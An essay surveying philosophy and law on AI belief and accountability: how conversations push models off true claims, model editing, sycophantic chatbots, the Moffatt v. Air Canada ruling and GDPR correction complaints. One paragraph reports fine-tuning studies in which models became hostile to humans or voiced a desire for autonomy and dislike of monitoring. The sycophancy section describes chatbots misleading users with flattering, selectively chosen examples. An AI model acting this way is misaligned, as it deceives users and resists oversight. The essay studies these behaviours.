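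The researchers found conversational paths on which a model gave up each proposition, and no model in either group was immune. The older models typically gave way within three to eight turns. Several newer ones resisted appeals to friendship, and their replies pointed out the inconsistencies the researchers were trying to exploit. They gave way later, after accepting general points about the limits of their knowledge and then treating those points as reasons against the particular claim.

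Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a claim as lost if any run lost it, so the study does not show how often models lose claims. They also counted a claim as lost whether the model endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement. They write in one place that every conversation ran for twenty turns and in another that it stopped at the first loss. None of this undermines the finding that a conversation can lead a model to lose a claim.

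The study also does not show that models have no core beliefs, and the researchers do not claim that it does. They tested five propositions without comparing them with less important ones, so 2 + 2 = 4 might still be much harder to dislodge than a museum's hours. They did not put people through the same conversations. A model that wrote "The Earth is flat" may also have been playing along, although the researchers excluded answers that said so openly.

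The expectation that some beliefs should be hard to lose draws partly on Wittgenstein. He thought that certain propositions, such as "I have hands", work like the hinges of a door, because they have to stay fixed if we are to inquire into anything else. We don't normally hold them on the basis of evidence, since they help determine what counts as evidence. Quine pictured beliefs as a web. Those at the edge, like the museum's hours, can change with little effect on the rest. Changing a belief near the centre would mean changing the many others it supports, but Quine thought any belief could be revised.

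On Wittgenstein's view, the model is already mistaken when it treats 2 + 2 = 4 as a claim it must defend, before it runs out of replies and drops the claim. Sokol and colleagues found that models kept their answers when they had a rebuttal and withdrew them when they didn't. A person who cannot answer a clever argument that she has no hands will usually conclude that something is wrong with the argument.

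She can be right to do so without knowing where the mistake is. Suppose that a user gets a model to accept *A*, then shows that *A* and a further premise *B* together imply that 2 + 2 is not 4. The laws of probability require that

P(*A* and *B*) ≤ 1 − P(2 + 2 = 4)

If the model's credence that 2 + 2 = 4 is 0.9999, its credence that *A* and *B* are both true can be at most 0.0001. The argument shows that the model must give something up, but it should take back *A* or reject *B* rather than give up arithmetic, however plausible *A* and *B* each seemed alone.

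So the failures look more like too much openness than an absence of commitment. The models defended their claims at first, sometimes at length, which would make little sense if they had nothing at stake in the conversation's score. But they lacked a sense of which claim to give up. This diagnosis explains suspending judgement better than it explains endorsing the falsehood. If a model can't know that 2 + 2 = 4 because it learned arithmetic from data, it can't know that 2 + 2 = 5 either, nor that the user is trustworthy. A consistent sceptic would doubt all three, so a model that goes on to assert the falsehood has started deferring to the user.

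Quine's web of belief suggests a way to check whether the belief has gone. Somebody who gave up 2 + 2 = 4 would have to change how she counts, shops and measures. If a model says that 2 + 2 = 5 and then adds up a restaurant bill correctly, it has stopped asserting that 2 + 2 = 4 but kept the belief, or at least the ability that depends on it. In an example from Sokol and colleagues, GPT-4o did change related claims. After accepting a flat Earth, it explained that ships shrink into the haze rather than sink below the horizon, and that the sun circles overhead like a lamp, though Sokol and colleagues note that it might have been reasoning from a supposition. Lampinen and colleagues' science questions kept their internal marks during long role-plays on other subjects, so it would be worth testing whether they also keep them when the scientific claim itself is under pressure.

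### Changing the weights

A developer who wants every user to read "open" can edit the model's weights so that it completes a prompt such as "On Mondays the museum is" with that word. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that researchers have not settled what a rational response to such a change would be.

An edit arrives without a source. An official notice, a rumour and a typing error would all reach the model as the same prompt and answer, so it has no basis for weighing them differently. The consequences of an edit are also often unclear. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, should it conclude that both are American, both Canadian or both something else? Developers also want a model to accept every correction they make themselves but resist false ones from untrustworthy users, and the standard tests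 don't distinguish the two kinds of correction.

Hase and colleagues also ask whose beliefs an edit changes. If a model simulates many people, changing one answer may affect some of these characters and not others. If the model is more like a database, we should blame the developer for any contradictions the edit leaves.

To measure the effects of editing, they built an artificial world from the facts in Wikidata, an online database. In this world some facts make others more likely, as when a person's education affects her probable occupation. They trained a small network with 83 million weights on text about it, and the network learned over 90% of the 100,000 facts. Because they had designed the world, they could calculate what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would believe after each edit:

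P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

Suppose that 80% of one school's graduates become architects and 10% of another's do. If a reasoner is 90% sure that a woman went to the first school rather than the second, the probability that she is an architect is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.73. If new evidence lowers the 90% to 5%, the probability falls to about 0.14.

The edits almost always succeeded in changing the school. But when the new school should also have changed the most likely occupation, the network's agreement with the ideal reasoner about that occupation dropped from 97% to 1%. In one example, the network gave the new school when prompted but did not accept the sentence saying that this claim was true. If a museum edit failed in the same way, the model would answer "open on Mondays" and still recommend Tuesday as the first possible day. Hase and colleagues point out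 that larger models might do better. Even before the edits, their network had not learned how "not" and "and" work.

More recent experiments have found that the effects of further training can also spread far beyond its subject. Beckmann and Butlin describe research from 2025 in which training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code led it to express hostility to humans and give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Training on secure code had no such effect. In another study, training a model on 600 short exchanges in which it claimed to be conscious led it to express a desire for autonomy and a dislike of being monitored. Training a model on facts about Hitler was enough to make it broadly malicious. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) makes a related claim and looks for effects on, for example, how confident a model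 says it is and whether it expects bad treatment.

Training on insecure code probably shifted the model towards a persona it could already play, because this was an easier way to fit the examples than learning a narrow habit. So a change to the weights can fail to update claims that follow from what the model was trained on, and can alter attitudes that don't follow from it. When someone revises a belief for a reason, the revision should spread to the beliefs and plans that depend on it. Learning the museum's new hours should change the speaker's plan for the week but not their character.

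A commitment must also last through a challenge. An experimenter could implant the claim "open" by training, then compare it with an opening hour that the model had learned ordinarily and held with equal confidence. The model should keep both claims when asked only "Are you sure?" and give up both when shown a new notice. An implanted claim that the model dropped at the first question would be too shallow to count as a belief, and one that it kept even after the new notice would not be answerable to truth.

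### Can a developer revise a model's belief for it?

Hofweber and colleagues treat changes to the weights as changes from outside, and Hase and colleagues give a reason to agree. Ordinary training doesn't teach a model to revise its beliefs as the world changes, because the texts and human ratings it learns from are fixed. So there is no reason to expect a few more steps of training on "open" to trigger a learned process of revision.

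The developer's involvement alone does not settle whose commitment it is, because that depends on whether the change came about through the learner's own way of assessing evidence. A teacher may choose a book in order to change a pupil's beliefs, but if the pupil weighs what it says, the change is still the pupil's own revision. It would not be if the teacher used hypnosis.

There is a little evidence that a model's existing standards can affect what it learns in training. Hase and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Krasheninnikov and colleagues in which models sometimes learned more, during further training, from sources that had proved more informative. A developer could test this with the museum example by training one copy of the model on texts that attribute "open" to a source with a good record, and another on the same number of texts that attribute it to a source with a bad record. If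 both copies ended up equally sure that the museum was open, training had instilled the answer regardless of the source's record. If the first copy became much surer than the second, the model's existing standards had affected what it learned.

An implanted claim can also become the model's own, just as a standard of evidence learned from adults can become a child's own. A model with the implanted claim "open" might later cite the notice to support it, or give it up when a newer notice contradicts it. The developer would have caused the belief, but the model would be keeping or revising it for a reason.

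Even then, the edit would only change the model's answer to "open" from now on. It would not retract the earlier answer, because nobody who was told "closed" would hear of the change. A user who asked last week and did not check would still have the wrong hours in her diary.

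## Who must answer for a model's false statement and correct it?

If a museum attendant had wrongly told the user that the museum was closed, she could go back and ask him why, complain about the day she lost and tell him to stop misinforming people. If he noticed the mistake first, he could ring her before Monday. A user who got the same answer from a chatbot can also object, but it is much less clear who owes her a reply.

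### What a speaker takes on

Marsili divides the commitment that comes with an assertion into two parts. The first is accountability, which means that other people may criticise the speaker, trust him less or otherwise penalise him if the claim is false. The second is discursive responsibility, the duty to defend the claim or take it back. These can fall to different people. For example, a press officer who joined a museum last week may have to defend its published hours without deserving blame if they are wrong.

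If an attendant says "I guess it's closed", a visitor can ask why he thinks so, but "Do you really know that?" would be an odd reply to a guess. If he says "It's closed on Mondays", the question is fair. Marsili adds that a challenge can also be out of place if the conversation has already settled the matter or the speaker never vouched for anything. When a chatbot states the hours without hedging, a user can fairly ask "Do you really know that?" If the company then points to a small notice saying that answers may be wrong, it is treating the chatbot's statement as a guess.

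A model can partly meet the discursive duty. When asked how it knows, it can cite the museum's notice or withdraw the claim, at least while the conversation lasts, though the reasons it gives may have had nothing to do with its answer. It is harder to hold the model accountable. Users can trust it less and developers can feed complaints into training, but neither is bad for the model, which according to *AI assertion* has no interests of its own. The company does have interests, and it can lose customers if it gets a bad reputation, but it usually can't explain why the model wrote "closed".

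### Does the company have to answer?

A responsibility gap arises when people would normally look for someone to hold responsible, but nobody fits. In 2004 Andreas Matthias gave the example of an office lift that learns from the building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer could neither predict nor control what the lift had learned to do. Critics reply that this is simply an accident, and that nobody has to be at fault for an accident.

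Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that the critics' reply doesn't work for speech:

1. Someone who asserts something owes it to the hearer in particular that the claim is true and that there is a good reason for it.
2. We can't describe what chatbots do without words such as "told" and "promised", which imply debts of this kind.
3. A chatbot doesn't seem able to owe anybody anything.
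4. The company doesn't owe the debt for each of the chatbot's statements either.

Those who hold that a chatbot speaks as its company's proxy reject the fourth step. Löhr accepts their view for purchases. If a customer orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes her an apology. But he also imagines a later Alexa that keeps learning in the customer's home. She tells it to turn the oven on at six and comes back to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect, because the device is still learning and everyone knew it would make mistakes. Löhr concludes that Amazon would have to answer for a product that never improved, but not for this one error.

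That conclusion doesn't follow from Amazon's inability to predict the error. A museum can't predict which visitors a trainee will misinform, but it owes them an apology because it put him at the desk knowing that trainees make mistakes. A developer similarly knows that some of its chatbot's answers will be false, and it decides whether to release the chatbot, what to warn users about and which subjects to block. Unlike the imagined Alexa, most chatbots have weights that stay fixed while people use them, so the developer can test the same network that the public will get.

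Löhr has a good answer to part of this. The user wanted to know why the chatbot said "closed", and an apology from the company doesn't explain that. So the proxy view deals with accountability better than with discursive responsibility. Löhr thinks we must either extend the notion of responsibility to some chatbots or conclude that they don't speak at all, and he prefers to extend it. But calling a chatbot responsible would not help the user unless somebody also built one that she could find again and that could remember and correct what it had told her.

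### Knowing something on nobody's word

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that if speakers must answer for what they assert, a machine's output isn't testimony, because machines can't be responsible for what they say. On their view, the output alone gives nobody a reason to believe anything. It can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for it.

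Sparrow and Flenady borrow an example from Brandom, in which a two-year-old walks into a room, announces that the house is on fire and makes no move to save his favourite toy. He doesn't grasp what follows from his words, so he can't really mean them. Their own explanation of why machines can't be responsible is that responsibility makes sense only for beings whose remorse or suffering we could recognise in a face or a body, and we have no idea what remorse would look like in a filing cabinet. They add that their conclusion needs only the widely shared premise that machines are not moral agents, whatever the reason.

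The conclusion is too strong as it stands. Narrow tree rings are a reason to believe that a summer was dry, even though nobody takes responsibility for that evidence. Similarly, a parent who heard the two-year-old would go and look. But some philosophers think a speaker's word is a special kind of reason, different from evidence like tree rings, because she offers an assurance on which the hearer may rely. If they are right, someone who learns from a chatbot has evidence but no assurance.

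Philosophers disagree about how to classify the beliefs people get from chatbots. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, says that accepted theories of testimony commonly exclude speaking machines. An alternative is to treat the chatbot as an instrument, a view for which Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, cites Saxena's *Assertion without a speaker*. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, rejects both classifications and proposes a third, "technology-based" belief. If Goldberg (2010), in *Assertion, Testimony and the Epistemic Significance of Speech*, is right that there can be testimony without assertion, then proving that models assert nothing would not prove that they cannot testify.

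Suppose a user has checked a chatbot's answers about 200 museums and found 196 of them correct. She asks about another museum and gets the correct answer that it is closed on Mondays. She has good evidence, and it seems natural to say that she knows. But if a friend doubts her, she can't refer him to anyone who vouched for the claim. She has to cite her own 200 checks, which may not be enough. If the four errors were all about small museums and this one is small, the 98% success rate is weak evidence that the answer is right. Saxena, in a phrase that Jülich quotes, says that nothing attaches "the address of a ground" to a particular output. A museum attendant's claim has such an address if he can point to the schedule behind the desk.

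### Mistaking agreement for evidence

People can allow for an instrument's errors if they know what the errors are like. A chatbot that agrees too readily is hard to correct for, because its error depends on what the user has just said. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) works out what happens to a perfectly rational user who doesn't realise that the chatbot's error depends on what they say.

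They use a task in which people must discover the rule behind a list of numbers. Suppose a user has seen 2, 4, 6. She is 70% sure that the numbers go up in twos and gives the other 30% to the right rule, that they are all even. Suppose also that one in five lists of even numbers happens to go up in twos. She tells the chatbot her favoured rule, and it picks an example to suit her, such as 8, 10, 12. She takes this as independent evidence, so by Bayes's rule her confidence becomes

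0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.92

After a second such list, it is about 0.98. A chatbot that chose examples at random from the lists that fit the true rule would have refuted her four times out of five.

Now imagine many users like her, who propose each rule as often as their confidence in it would suggest. After one example, 76% of them have seen a list that goes up in twos and are 92% sure of the wrong rule, while the other 24% have ruled it out. Their average confidence in it is 0.76 × 0.92, or 0.70, exactly where it began. Batista and Griffiths prove this in general: if *d*₀ is what the users knew at first and *d*₁ is the agreeable chatbot's example, then for any hypothesis *h*

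average of P(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = P(*h* | *d*₀)

So as a group the users learn nothing, though most of them feel surer.

Batista and Griffiths then ran the task with 557 people and GPT-5.1. Everyone began with 2, 4, 6 and saw two more lists, each time guessing the rule and rating from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. The correct rule was that all three numbers were even. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the new lists.

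| How the chatbot chose the lists | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1's default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To conflict with the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

In a fifth group, where the chatbot had instructions to be enthusiastic and validating, 11.8% found the rule.

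The effects on confidence are large and fairly secure. The evidence on discovery is weaker, because the difference between fitting and conflicting lists could be due to chance, and the researchers did not preregister the comparison between the default and random lists. In the random group, 16% of people dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with 2% of those who saw fitting lists. The task also favors the theory, since the true rule is broader than the one most people think of first.

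This kind of harm is hard to challenge. Batista and Griffiths told the chatbot to show only lists that satisfied the true rule, even when it was flattering a participant's guess, so it could mislead people without giving them a false example to object to. In the museum conversation, a user who says "I think it is open" and hears "You are right" may count her own opinion twice and so be less likely to check. Customers may not punish the company either, because people in an earlier study that the researchers cite rated agreeable answers more highly and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

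### Wording stronger than its support

A claim can also mislead by sounding better supported than it is. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, tries to measure this in 225 argumentative texts: 75 by experts, 75 by other people and 75 by four models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model marked three things in each text. The first was rhetorical devices, such as a run of three parallel phrases. The second was genuine signs of how well supported a claim is, such as "may" or a mention of the evidence. The third was "performed hesitancy", which sounds cautious without identifying anything uncertain. With each count divided by the number of sentences, the score is

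divergence = devices × performed hesitancy / (genuine signs + 1)

The models' texts averaged 0.017, the experts' 0.009 and the other people's 0.012. The models used the three-part phrase 7.1 times per text and the experts 3.7 times. Performed hesitancy appeared twice as often in the models' texts as in either human group's.

However, the score is a poor measure of overstatement because it multiplies by performed hesitancy. A text that never hedges gets a perfect score of zero, even if it has no support for claims such as "The museum is closed on Mondays". The genuine signs also make little difference, since the models averaged 0.242 per sentence and the experts 0.283, which changes the denominator by only about 3%. Most of the gap between the models and the experts therefore seems to come from empty hedging. That is a real finding about style, although Bakhshi did not fully check the labelling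 against human judges, and nobody checked whether the texts' claims were true.

### The airline and its chatbot

In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia had to decide who answers for a chatbot's false statement. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline didn't give the reduction after travel, as a page linked from the answer explained. When Moffatt complained, an employee admitted the chatbot's words had been misleading and said the airline had noted the problem, but the airline still refused the refund.

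In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he rejected the argument. He held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or the chatbot. Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He also held that customers need not check one part of a company's website against another. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

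Rivers did not need to decide whether the chatbot believed or asserted anything, and the airline never explained how the chatbot worked. His decision is the legal counterpart of the reply to Löhr's fourth step, because it holds that a company that gives its customers a chatbot must answer for the chatbot's individual mistakes, including ones the company didn't foresee. The decision doesn't bind other courts, though, and it concerned what a company's chatbot said about that company's fares, so it would apply much better to a chatbot on the museum's website than to a general-purpose one.

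A case about a general-purpose chatbot had the opposite outcome. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the American radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for the company. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and the journalist had not believed the claim. Defamation and negligent misrepresentation have different requirements, so the two decisions don't conflict. But they suggest that a warning may protect a developer even though it would be a poor excuse for a company describing its own prices.

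The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made it easier to prove a claim over harm from AI. It has since withdrawn the proposal, as a commentary on AIhub notes. A separate 2024 directive treats software as a product and makes producers liable for defects, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, so a person couldn't use it to claim back a wasted train fare.

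### A right to correction

Compensating someone who relied on a false statement doesn't correct the statement. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation does require organisations to correct information about people. They must take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate (Article 5), and a person can require them to correct mistakes about her without undue delay (Article 16).

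The privacy organisation noyb has used these rules against OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could only block certain answers, which would also have hidden other information about the person. In March 2025 noyb complained in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely said he had been convicted of murdering two of his children, and had mixed this with true details such as his home town. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

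Both complaints depend on the difference between correcting an answer and correcting the weights. A web search changes only the context, so the falsehood could return when the search is off. Changing the weights is unreliable, as Hase and colleagues found when their edits failed to spread to related facts. Authorities have also disagreed about whether weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that they do not, in which case people's rights would apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not to the model. That December, the European Data Protection Board said that it depends on the model.

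A task force of the European authorities concluded in May 2024 that warning users about ChatGPT's errors was helpful but not enough to satisfy the accuracy rule. This is stricter than the Georgia court's approach, and it makes sense because a warning to readers doesn't help the person a statement is about.

The regulation also helps the people who heard the falsehood, at least somewhat. Under Article 19, an organisation that corrects personal data must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Read plainly, this could cover a chatbot's users, though a developer with millions of them would surely claim the exception. The regulation doesn't cover the museum's opening hours, because they are not personal data.

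### No certificate, no flat statement

Damages and corrections come after a falsehood has gone out, but Jülich proposes to stop some unsupported statements beforehand. In high-stakes matters such as law, health and public debate, a machine would be allowed to assert or deny a claim outright only if it could supply a certificate, a record of grounds that auditors can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it would have to answer "Undetermined". The idea adapts a principle of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who would not accept that a statement is either true or false until someone had a way to prove or disprove it.

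In Jülich's fictional example, citizens ask a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption when he awarded oil leases. A declared standard divides the charge into six parts: he held the office, he awarded the leases, they were priced below the market, he received a benefit, it was worth at least $500,000, and it was in exchange for the leases. At first, official records establish only the first two. Incomplete records put the benefit between $300,000 and $800,000, so it may not have reached the threshold. The chatbot therefore answers "Undetermined" and names what is missing. Later, a congressional committee finds that he received the benefit in exchange for the leases, and new records establish the low prices and put the benefit between $760,000 and $840,000. Every part is now supported, so the chatbot may assert the charge.

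A certificate requires someone to verify that a source supports the claim about the particular case, without relying on the model that extracted it. A confidence score or a link to a respectable source is not enough. A genuine report about a different lease, for example, would fail this check. The certificate must also come with a procedure for challenging it. Jülich would not demand a certificate for opening hours, but one for "closed" might contain the museum's current notice, a check that the notice covers this branch and this Monday, and the name of an office that handles disputes.

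A certificate meets the discursive half of Marsili's commitment in advance, because it answers "How do you know?" when the claim is made. It does not provide accountability, and Jülich says that people must still take responsibility. The Moffatt decision, by contrast, made a company pay for its chatbot's statement but did not give the chatbot better grounds for the next one.

Under the proposal, a system would leave some questions unanswered, and Jülich does not estimate how many. He does prove that a system must sometimes withhold a certified yes or no unless it has a procedure that settles every case within its scope and resources. A rough calculation suggests that this could happen often. If a charge has six parts and the system can certify each of them 90% of the time, independently of the others, it can certify all six only 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the time. It would then withhold nearly half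 of the true assertions. A company could make the share of withheld answers look smaller by declaring hard questions out of scope, so Jülich wants exclusions counted separately.

Denials would be even rarer. Failing to find proof of corruption does not justify denying it, and to deny a general charge the system would have to rule out every payment and favour that might count. An innocent official could therefore remain "Undetermined" indefinitely, which readers might take as a hint of guilt. Jülich suggests that the system also assess specific allegations, such as one payment for one lease, because evidence can refute those.

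It is also uncertain how many people would look at a certificate. Jülich cites a 2026 experiment on political searches in which listing an answer's sources did not clearly make people more inclined to check it. He takes this as a reason not to leave the checking to individual readers. But if most readers read only the verdict, their protection depends on how well the auditors work.

Withholding an answer can do harm. Jülich imagines a benefits office that must decide a citizen's claim by a legal deadline while its system returns "Undetermined". Officials still have to choose whether to pay, refuse or look for more evidence. People with incomplete records would face this more often, and they may also be the people a delay would hurt most.
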